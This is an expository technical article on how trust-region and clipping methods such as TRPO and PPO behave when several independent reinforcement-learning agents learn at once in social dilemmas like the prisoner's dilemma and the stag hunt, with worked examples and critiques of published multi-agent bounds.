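# Trust-region updates, gradient variance and cooperation among independent learners

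## Games, independent learners and trust regions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training repeatedly updates the policy. Each update is based on a limited sample of experience, so it can easily be too large or in the wrong direction. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy, while variance control reduces the noise in the estimated direction of the update. Both methods were developed for a single agent whose surroundings do not learn. Their effect is less clear when several agents learn at the same time, each for its own reward.

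Two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each choosing to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both start by cooperating half the time and update their policies after every batch of games. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does, so each agent's updates make it less likely to cooperate. This moves the pair towards mutual defection, where each gets 1 instead of the 3 available from mutual cooperation. Limiting the size of each update might only slow this decline. It might also protect a pair that already cooperates from one unlucky batch of data, or even change which outcome the agents reach.

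### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Each cell of the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability $y$, cooperating earns $3y$ on average and defecting earns $5y + (1-y) = 1 + 4y$. Defecting earns $1 + y$ more, which is at least 1, so it is the better choice in a single round whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and in this game both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each.

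According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

Game theorists write the four payoffs as $T$ (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), $R$ (the reward for mutual cooperation), $P$ (the punishment for mutual defection) and $S$ (the sucker's payoff). *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the usual conditions, $T > R > P > S$ and $2R > T + S$. The second ensures that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, the pair earns 6 per round by always cooperating and 5 by taking turns.

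The prisoner's dilemma gives players two reasons to defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) calls the gain from exploiting a cooperator, $T - R$, greed, and the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting, $P - S$, fear. In the table above, greed is 2 and fear is 1. The stag hunt has fear but no greed. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both, so a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

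| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hunt hare (defect) | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields $3y$ and defecting yields $2y + (1-y) = 1 + y$, so cooperating is better exactly when $y$ exceeds one half. Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on their starting policies. The set of starting policies that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction.

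Both are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. More specifically, they are social dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation is better for everyone than mutual defection, but greed or fear gives each player a reason to defect. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a common-reward game if each player receives the sum of the two payoffs in each cell, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. Each player then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the game is no longer a dilemma. Most of the theory of trust regions with several agents concerns teams with a common reward. A proof that a team's shared return never falls does not automatically extend to games in which one player's gain can be the other's loss.

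### Repetition, memory and tit-for-tat

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did before. In a single round, a player cannot answer a defection. Payoffs in later rounds are weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff $k$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used $\gamma = 0.96$ in their experiments with this game in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. At that value, a payoff seventeen rounds away counts about half as much as one now, and a payoff of 3 in every round is worth $3/(1-0.96) = 75$ in total.

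A player with one step of memory chooses its move using only the previous round. Its policy is therefore a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The column headings give the player's own move first.

| Strategy | Opening | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
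| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is the standard example of reciprocity, which means cooperating on condition that the other cooperates. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a partner who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 75. A partner who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 29. A partner who alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of about 64. With these payoffs, permanent cooperation earns the most of the three at any discount factor above two thirds. It ties with alternation at two thirds and earns less than alternation below that.

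Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when they give enough weight to future rewards. Two permanent defectors are also in equilibrium, since cooperating with a permanent defector earns 0 instead of 1. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair of equilibria to explain why convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. Repeated games typically have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them bad for everybody, and a learning rule can settle on any of them without malfunctioning. Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised agents following their own gradients learn to defect with high probability.

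Payoffs vary across such experiments, which affects comparisons of their results. Foerster and colleagues used 0, −1, −2 and −3 for $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$, and Meulemans and colleagues used 2, 1, 0 and −1, which is the same game with 2 added to every payoff. The 5, 3, 1, 0 version has the same greed as theirs but half the fear, both measured relative to the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

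Tit-for-tat is also not the best strategy in general. A single accidental defection sets off a run of retaliation between two strict tit-for-tat players. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a generous version that sometimes forgives a defection is evolutionarily more stable under noise. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across the full range of conditions. Tit-for-tat is mainly useful in the study of learning as a marker, because a pair of agents that ends up near it has learned conditional cooperation, which is sturdier than merely happening to cooperate.

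### What "without communication" means

An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A naive learner is an independent learner that follows the gradient of its own return and ignores that the other agents are learning.

"Without communication" means that the agents send no messages, share no parameters, exchange no gradients and have no central critic. A critic is a learned estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation, and a central critic draws on information from all the agents during training.

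An agent may still observe the other agent's past actions and the outcomes of past rounds, as tit-for-tat requires, and may estimate the other's policy from them. A move can also serve as a signal, as a retaliatory defection does. But the agent cannot directly read the other's policy or planned update.

Many algorithms described as "independent" or "decentralized" fail this test. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, analysed two widely used methods for teams, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO. Multi-agent PPO has a central critic. Independent PPO gives each agent a critic that uses only local information, but in the form they describe, all agents share the same policy and critic networks, so their learning is heavily coordinated. The learners in the experiments of Baumann and colleagues also used a central critic, and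 the basic method of Foerster and colleagues gives each agent access to the other's exact parameters. Such sharing is often harmless in a laboratory, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that sharing information in training is usually very costly, and that it becomes impossible when different parties must develop their agents separately. Those are also the cases in which interests are most likely to conflict.

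### Policy gradients and the advantage

A policy-gradient method treats the policy as a function $\pi_\theta$ of adjustable parameters $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. To find that direction it needs to know which actions did better than usual. The advantage measures this:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on, and $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy also picks the first action. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator of the gradient as

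$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

an average over a batch of $N$ sampled moves, in which $\hat A_i$ is the estimated advantage of move $i$. An action with a positive advantage becomes more probable and an action with a negative advantage less so.

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma where both agents cooperate with probability 0.5, cooperating earns 1.5 on average, defecting earns 3, and the current policy, which mixes them equally, earns 2.25. The advantage of cooperating is therefore −0.75 and that of defecting is +0.75. Baumann and colleagues used a single parameter $\theta$ to control the probability of cooperation through the logistic function $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. With this parameterization, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is −0.375, so the update lowers the probability of cooperation. These values are exact, but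 a real learner has only a sample, in which the other agent may have cooperated more or less than half the time. The gradient variance measures how widely the learner's estimates spread around −0.375.

The estimator is accurate at the policy that produced the data and becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. Taking repeated steps on one batch would save a lot of data, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues warn that doing so with the plain estimator is not well justified and often leads to destructively large updates. A learner that reuses its data therefore needs some measure of how far its policy has moved.

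### Measuring a change of policy

Total variation is the simpler of the two usual measures. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

With two actions, the total variation is the size of the change in the probability of cooperating. A move from 0.5 to 0.4 has a total variation of 0.1.

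The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows without limit as the probability under $q$ of an outcome that is possible under $p$ approaches zero. For the move from 0.5 to 0.4 it is $0.5\log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.6)$, about 0.0204. Swapping the two policies gives 0.0201, so it is not quite symmetric. The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence (in the example, 0.01 against 0.0204), so a limit on KL also limits total variation. Either quantity can serve as the update radius, the largest policy change allowed in one update.

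### Why a small enough step is safe

The practical difficulty is to judge a new policy from data that the old policy produced. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from an exact identity that Kakade and Langford had published in 2002. The return of a new policy $\tilde\pi$ equals the return of the old policy $\pi$ plus the old advantages, averaged over the actions that $\tilde\pi$ would take in the situations that $\tilde\pi$ would visit. Data from the old policy can supply every part of this except how often the new policy would visit each situation. So they substituted the old visiting frequencies $\rho_\pi$ and obtained a surrogate objective:

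$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\sum_a \tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

$J$ stands for the expected discounted return. At the old policy the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as the true return, which already implies that some sufficiently small step will help. It leaves open how small. Their theorem, the bound behind the algorithm known as TRPO, answers with a penalty:

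$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage.

The error in the surrogate scales with $\alpha^2$ because it is the product of two quantities that each scale with $\alpha$. The first is the change in how often states are visited, which is the surrogate's only source of error and is roughly proportional to $\alpha$. The second is the difference between the new policy's average advantage and the old policy's, which is zero. This difference is also proportional to $\alpha$. One of the two proofs illustrates this by running both policies on the same random draws. They can then pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step, so their histories rarely diverge when $\alpha$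 is small.

Halving a small step halves the gain in the surrogate but quarters the penalty. So if the surrogate can improve at all, the gain exceeds the penalty for small enough steps, and the true return must rise. An agent that knows its advantages exactly and maximises the right-hand side at every update therefore never gets worse.

The theorem can guarantee improvement only when the policy change $\alpha$ is small. The action probabilities in any situation shift by at most $2\alpha$ in total, and the discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the surrogate gain is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Even at this maximum, the gain exceeds the penalty only while $\alpha < (1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.021 for the discount factor of 0.96 from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. If the probability of cooperating changes by more than about two percentage points in any of the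 five situations, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty their theory recommends would make the steps very small. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the visited situations, below a chosen radius $\delta$. The policies that satisfy this constraint form the trust region. Because TRPO uses the average divergence instead of the maximum, and sampled advantages instead of exact ones, strict monotonic improvement is no longer guaranteed, though the experiments support it as a tendency. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) recovered part of the theory by deriving a limit, dependent on $\delta$, on how much such a step can lower the return. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates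 the original bound for training language models and adds that it holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction.

The argument so far concerns one learner. It also holds in a mixed-motive game if the other player keeps a fixed policy with one step of memory, because that player is then part of the environment and the proof does not require the players' interests to align. Even then, the theorem's guarantee covers only the learner's own return. Once the other players update too, the environment is no longer stationary and, as Sun and colleagues show for teams, the argument fails as it stands.

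### Clipping, with one update worked through

TRPO needs a fairly elaborate optimiser, which approximates the objective by a straight line and the constraint by a quadratic. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims for a similar effect with ordinary gradient steps. It works with the probability ratio $r_t = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, which equals 1 before the update, and maximises

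$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where a typical clipping range is $\epsilon = 0.2$. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that brings nothing. For a negative advantage the reward for lowering the probability stops at 0.8. Taking the minimum of the two terms keeps the estimate pessimistic: when a ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pulls it back.

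Suppose one of the two agents that cooperate half the time updates while the other's policy stays fixed. Defection has an advantage of +0.75, so its probability may profitably rise from 0.5 to $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Cooperation has an advantage of −0.75, so its probability may profitably fall to $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Both limits give the same new policy, which cooperates with probability 0.4 and differs from the old one by a total variation of 0.1 and a KL divergence of about 0.02. By chance, that is also roughly the KL divergence that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured after their first update on Hopper, a simulated robotics task. In the single-round game, the learner's expected payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.40, while the other agent's falls from 2.25 to 1.90. The update is acceptable by the standard of the trust region, but it lowers the pair's combined payoff from 4.50 to 4.30.

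The worked case makes clipping look a little better than it is, because the old policy was evenly balanced. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further, but it does not limit the overall policy change. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.9. The incentive from samples of defection ends when the probability of defection reaches 0.12, but samples of cooperation still have a negative advantage and keep lowering the probability of cooperation until it reaches 0.72. With the same $\epsilon$, the KL divergence is about 0.098, nearly five times as large as in the worked case.

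*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, but that clipping has theoretical support from mirror learning, a more general framework with its own improvement guarantees. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to the trust-region constraint that avoids TRPO's second-order computation, which seems the fairest description. PPO's steps are also much larger than the TRPO bound can cover. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a change of 0.1 in the probability of cooperating is nearly five times the largest change the bound could cover.

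The case for clipping is mostly empirical. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipping, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |
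| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |

The version with no limit on the update scored below zero overall because of one task, the half cheetah, so the gap overstates the harm on a typical task. Twenty-one runs per setting is also a modest sample. Still, every version with some limit did far better than the one without. Each environment had a single learner, with no other player whose interests could conflict with its own.

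### Two meanings of trust

The "trust" in "trust region" refers to trust in data. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the constraint as marking the region where the surrogate can be trusted. The surrogate can be trusted there because, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, limiting the change in policy also limits the change in the situations the agent meets. Data collected under the old policy therefore remains a fair guide to the new policy's returns while the two policies are close.

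In discussions of cooperation, trust usually means expecting someone else to cooperate. The stag hunt depends on trust so clearly that it is also called the trust dilemma, and Baumann and colleagues use "fear" to mean what an agent loses if that expectation proves wrong. A simple policy-gradient learner has no explicit expectation of this kind. The closest equivalent is how often the other agent cooperated in the learner's own data, because that frequency determines the advantages.

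An agent can have fully reliable data and still have no reason to expect its partner to cooperate. Suppose two players in a stag hunt each choose stag 40 per cent of the time. Against such a partner, stag earns 1.2 on average and hare earns 1.4, so the gradient points towards hare. Shrinking the update radius makes the old data more reliable but does not change that direction. If both players choose stag 60 per cent of the time, stag earns 1.8 and hare earns 1.6, and the same rule with the same radius moves them towards cooperation.

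## What bounded updates guarantee when several agents learn at once

The bound behind TRPO assumes a single learner in an environment that stays as it was when the learner collected its data. When two agents learn at the same time, each computes its update as if the other's policy were fixed, but both policies change. Each update may be an improvement by itself, yet the two together can leave both agents worse off, even if they share the same reward.

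### Two good updates that combine badly

Suppose two agents receive the same reward: 0 if both choose action 0, 2 if exactly one of them chooses action 1, and −1 if both choose action 1. Both start by always choosing action 0. Either agent could raise the reward to 2 by switching to action 1 alone, but if both switch, the reward falls to −1.

Now suppose that each agent shifts only a probability $d$ to action 1. Exactly one of them then chooses action 1 with probability $2d(1-d)$, and both do with probability $d^2$, so the expected reward is

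$$2\cdot 2d(1-d) - d^2 = 4d - 5d^2.$$

A shift of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.35, while the full switch gives −1. Any shift smaller than 0.8 improves on the starting reward of 0, and a shift of 0.4 gives the highest reward, 0.8.

The term $4d$ is the sum of the two agents' predicted gains. Each prediction treats the partner as staying at action 0, which gives a gain of $2d$. The term $5d^2$ corrects for the rounds in which both choose action 1, where the predictions add up to 4 but the actual reward is −1. As with a single learner, the correction shrinks faster than the predicted gain, so a small enough pair of updates is safe. This holds because the agents share a reward. If their interests conflict, one agent's update can reduce the other's reward by an amount proportional to $d$, and smaller steps do not remove that loss.

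Safe updates can still lead to a mediocre result. If both agents keep taking the same small steps, the reward rises until each chooses action 1 with probability 0.4. Both actions then earn 0.8 on average, so neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, although the pair could earn 2 if one always chose action 1 and the other never did. A small difference between the agents would grow, because action 0 is better when the partner chooses action 1 more than 40 per cent of the time. Two agents that run the same policy in the same situation cannot develop such a difference.

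### How other agents' updates change the environment

In a repeated game, the partner's policy helps determine which situation comes next. Suppose both players in the iterated prisoner's dilemma cooperated last round and the learner now cooperates again. If an update lowers the partner's probability of cooperating in this situation from 0.9 to 0.7, the learner's same action leads to mutual cooperation seven times in ten instead of nine, so the data it collected before the update no longer matches the game it is playing.

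TRPO's proof assumes that the situations an agent meets change only when its own policy does. This holds only if the transition probabilities, which determine the next situation given the current one and the agent's action, stay fixed. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the change in an agent's transitions into an endogenous part, which comes from its own update, and an exogenous part, which comes from the other agents' updates. The exogenous part is the non-stationarity that invalidates the single-agent proof.

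They then divide the exogenous part among the other agents by replacing one old policy at a time. Write $\Delta$ for the shift in an agent's transitions, with the policies before the change below and those after it above. For two agents,

$$\Delta_{\pi_1,\pi_2}^{\tilde\pi_1,\tilde\pi_2} \;=\; \Delta_{\pi_1,\pi_2}^{\tilde\pi_1,\pi_2} \;+\; \Delta_{\tilde\pi_1,\pi_2}^{\tilde\pi_1,\tilde\pi_2}.$$

With more agents, the sum has one term for each. The equation is exact for steps of any size, but its second term describes a change that starts after agent 1 has updated. The same is true of rewards in the worked game, where replacing the first agent's policy raises the expected reward by $2d$, and then replacing the second agent's policy raises it by $2d - 5d^2$. An algorithm that evaluates both replacements on data from the old policies estimates a gain of $2d$ for each, so it overestimates the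 total gain by $5d^2$.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their exact surrogate would need samples from every intermediate combination of old and new policies. No practical algorithm collects these, so the team accepts a biased estimate from a single set of samples.

### A bound for simultaneous updates

Independent PPO and multi-agent PPO compute a separate probability ratio for each agent. TRPO's theorem carries over directly only if the whole team counts as one agent, whose action is the combination of everyone's actions and whose ratio is the product of the individual ratios. To justify separate ratios, Sun and colleagues derived a new bound for teams with a common reward:

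$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_{\pi_k}(\tilde\pi_j) \;-\; \frac{2N\gamma A_{\max}\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right\}$$

The left side is the change in agent $k$'s expected return when all $N$ agents update. Each $U_{\pi_k}(\tilde\pi_j)$ is a surrogate for the contribution of agent $j$'s update to that return. As before, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The policy change $\alpha$ is now the sum of all the agents' total variation distances, averaged over the situations agent $k$ visits.

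To evaluate this bound, agent $k$ needs the old and new action probabilities of every other agent. The surrogate also applies agent $j$'s policy to agent $k$'s situations and actions. This makes sense when the agents share one policy network, but much less sense when different parties built them. An independent learner could not compute the sum or check $\alpha$.

An agent could, however, follow the practical rule that Sun and colleagues draw from the bound. If an agent's ratios all stay between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, its total variation is at most $\epsilon$, because total variation equals the probability gained by the actions that became more likely, and each of these gains at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its previous probability. The total over $N$ agents is then at most $N\epsilon$, so a team can keep the total within $\delta$ by giving each agent a radius of $\delta/N$.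 The agents don't need to exchange messages during training, but each must know how many others there are, and all must follow the rule.

A larger version of the worked game shows why the number of agents matters. Let $N$ agents share a reward of 2 for every agent that chooses action 1, minus 5 for every pair of agents that both do. With two agents this is the original game. If each shifts a probability $d$, the expected reward is

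$$2Nd - \tfrac{5}{2}N(N-1)d^2.$$

The predicted gain grows with the number of agents, but the correction grows with the number of pairs of agents. When each agent shifts by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.35 with two agents but falls by 0.25 with ten. If ten agents split the two agents' total shift of 0.2, each shifts by 0.02 and the reward rises by 0.31.

### Why the theorem does not guarantee improvement

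The penalty in Sun and colleagues' theorem is proportional to $\alpha$, whereas TRPO's is proportional to $\alpha^2$. With a linear penalty, shrinking the step reduces the gain and the penalty at the same rate, so it doesn't change which is larger.

The penalty nearly always exceeds the surrogate gain. Agent $j$'s surrogate weights the advantages by its changes in action probability. The absolute changes add up to twice its total variation, so the agents' surrogates together cannot exceed $2A_{\max}\alpha$. The penalty is $2A_{\max}\alpha$ multiplied by $N\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. That factor reaches 1 when $\gamma = 1/(N+1)$, which is one third for two agents. Above that discount factor, the bound is negative for every update that changes a policy. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the value from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the penalty for two agents is at least 48 times the largest possible gain.

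Sun and colleagues write that directly maximising their lower bound yields monotonic improvement. This is true, but for ordinary discount factors the maximum is at $\alpha = 0$, so the agents would never update and their performance would stay the same.

The linear penalty comes from one step in the paper's appendix. As in TRPO's proof, the surrogate's error is a product of two factors that both shrink with the policy change. The first factor is the change in how often agent $k$ visits each situation, which the appendix bounds in proportion to $\alpha$. The second is the effect of agent $j$'s policy change on the average advantage, but the appendix replaces this factor with the constant $A_{\max}$.

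If the second factor keeps its dependence on the policy change and the rest of the proof stands, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha\,\alpha_{\max},$$

where $\alpha_{\max}$ adds up each agent's largest total variation in any situation. This penalty is quadratic, and for a single agent it is essentially TRPO's. It would again make small enough steps safe whenever the surrogates add up to a gain proportional to the step. It also depends on the number of agents only through the total policy change, which supports dividing the radius by $N$. The flaw therefore looks repairable, though the published theorem does not include the repair.

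Even the repaired bound would be useful only if the agents shared a reward. Agent $k$'s return depends on every agent's surrogate term, and agents with other goals have no reason to make their terms positive for agent $k$.

Such bounds also do not fully describe PPO in practice, which combines clipping with learned critics and several passes over the same data. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) attributes the shortage of convergence theory for PPO to clipping, surrogate bias and data reuse. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su and Liu, 2026) derives guarantees under explicit assumptions about coverage and the critic, but describes the interactions among PPO's components as incompletely understood. Neither analysis covers several agents learning at once.

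### Clipping in StarCraft teams

Sun and colleagues tested their rule on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which a team of units tries to defeat an opposing team. The agents shared a reward and a policy network.

Clipping did not keep the ratios within the nominal range. On a map with five agents, some ratios exceeded 1.2 with clipping at 0.1 and reached 1.6 with clipping at 0.3. The range widened as the agents made more passes over the same data. Clipping still limited the policy change considerably. In the first round of updates, which made 100 passes, clipping at 0.1 kept every agent's average total variation below 0.2. Without clipping, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. The total for the team grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, as the rule assumes.

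In the comparison of returns on four maps, clipping at 0.1 gave steady improvement and the best results. With clipping at 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon levelled off at poor policies, especially in teams of 10 and 27. This alone is weak evidence about non-stationarity, because overly wide clipping can also harm a single learner. The effect of team size is stronger evidence. The large teams did better with clipping values such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, although 0.01 made the steps too small for effective learning in teams of five and eight.

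Independent PPO and multi-agent PPO performed about equally well on four maps. Sun and colleagues show that the two methods have the same objective once their critics have converged, because the local critic's estimate is then the central critic's estimate averaged over what the other agents observe. They conclude that the choice of critic may matter less than the trust region. This is encouraging for learners without a central critic, but the agents shared network parameters in both methods.

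In teams of 10 and 27 agents, clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately. The difference was present at a clipping value of 0.1 and grew as the value rose to 0.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that dividing the trust region equally among agents may be inefficient. Some of the difference may also reflect the tighter limit under joint clipping. If each agent's ratio may rise to 1.1, the joint ratio can reach about 2.6 with 10 agents and 13 with 27, whereas joint clipping at 0.1 removes the incentive to raise the joint ratio beyond 1.1. Joint clipping also requires advantage values for the agents' combined actions, which independent learners do not have.

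### Updating in turn

Three designs from 2021 replace the equal, simultaneous step with more elaborate methods, but none suits agents that share nothing in training. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) updates the agents one after another. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) learns a separate radius for each agent. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) chooses between old and new policies by solving a small game.

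| Design | Rewards | What the agents share in training |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in turn (Kuba and colleagues) | One common reward | An estimate of the joint advantage, and the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated |
| Learned radii (Li and colleagues) | Rewards may differ, but no two agents may have a conflict of interest | Observations and actions, through central critics and a network that sets the radii |
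| Small game over policies (Wen and colleagues) | Any rewards | Their current and proposed policies, but no central critic |

Kuba and colleagues use a simple game to illustrate the case for taking turns. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their common reward is the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. A KL radius of 0.5 lets each agent move its mean by up to 1.

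The second agent's mean is positive, so the first agent raises its own to 0.75. The first agent's mean was negative when they collected the data, so the second agent lowers its own to −0.75. The expected reward drops to about −0.56. If the second agent waits and responds to the first agent's new mean, it raises its own to 1.25 and the expected reward becomes about 0.94. The update fails because it is both simultaneous and too large. With a KL radius below 0.125, both agents could update at once and the reward would still rise.

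Taking turns also solves the worked game. Once the first agent has switched to action 1, the second would get −1 for switching and 2 for staying, so it stays.

The method relies on an exact decomposition of the joint advantage. The advantage of a combined action equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first agent's action, and so on along the line. At the start of the worked game, action 1 has an advantage of 2 for the first agent. Given that choice, action 1 has an advantage of −3 for the second agent, and the sum is the correct joint advantage of −1. With this decomposition, Kuba and colleagues extend TRPO's bound to a team:

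$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left[L_m - C\,D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^m,\tilde\pi^m)\right]$$

Here $L_m$ is the expected advantage of the $m$th agent's new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it, and $C = 4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. An agent can make its bracket zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so it never needs to accept a negative one. For small steps, the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the policy change, so an agent with something to gain can make its bracket positive by taking a small enough step. Sun and colleagues' published bound usually does not allow this.

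If the agents know their advantages exactly and maximise their brackets in turn, the team's return never falls. Kuba and colleagues also prove that with a random order of updates, the policies approach Nash equilibria. The equilibrium they approach may not be the best one. In the worked game, it is also a Nash equilibrium for each agent to choose action 1 with probability 0.4, although this earns only 0.8. The proof also depends on the common reward, because the brackets add up to a change in a single return that all the agents share.

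HATRPO, the practical version, replaces the largest KL divergence with an average one, as TRPO does. HAPPO replaces the constraint with clipping. In both, each agent weights the old data by the product of the earlier agents' probability ratios. This product can become noisy when many agents have already updated.

In the StarCraft benchmark, HATRPO, HAPPO and multi-agent PPO all reached a 100 per cent win rate on the three maps that Kuba and colleagues tried. They concluded that the benchmark was so easy that it could not distinguish the methods, which also weakens the evidence from ties between independent and multi-agent PPO. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where separate agents control the parts of a simulated robot, HATRPO and HAPPO did better than independent and multi-agent PPO in every task, and the gap grew with the number of agents.

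Taking turns may not explain all of that gap, because the two PPO baselines also shared their policy parameters, while HATRPO and HAPPO gave each agent its own. Kuba and colleagues show that sharing can greatly reduce the reward a team earns. In one of their games, a team earns 1 only if a particular half of the agents chooses action 0 and the other half action 1, or the reverse. A shared policy can do no better than choose at random, which earns at most $2/2^n$ of the best reward with $n$ agents, or 1/512 with ten.

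### Dividing the radius unequally

Dividing the radius equally assumes that every agent's update is equally disruptive. Li and colleagues give the example of three agents, two of which affect each other while the third affects neither. Giving each agent an equal share of the total radius restricts the third needlessly and leaves the other two with too much freedom.

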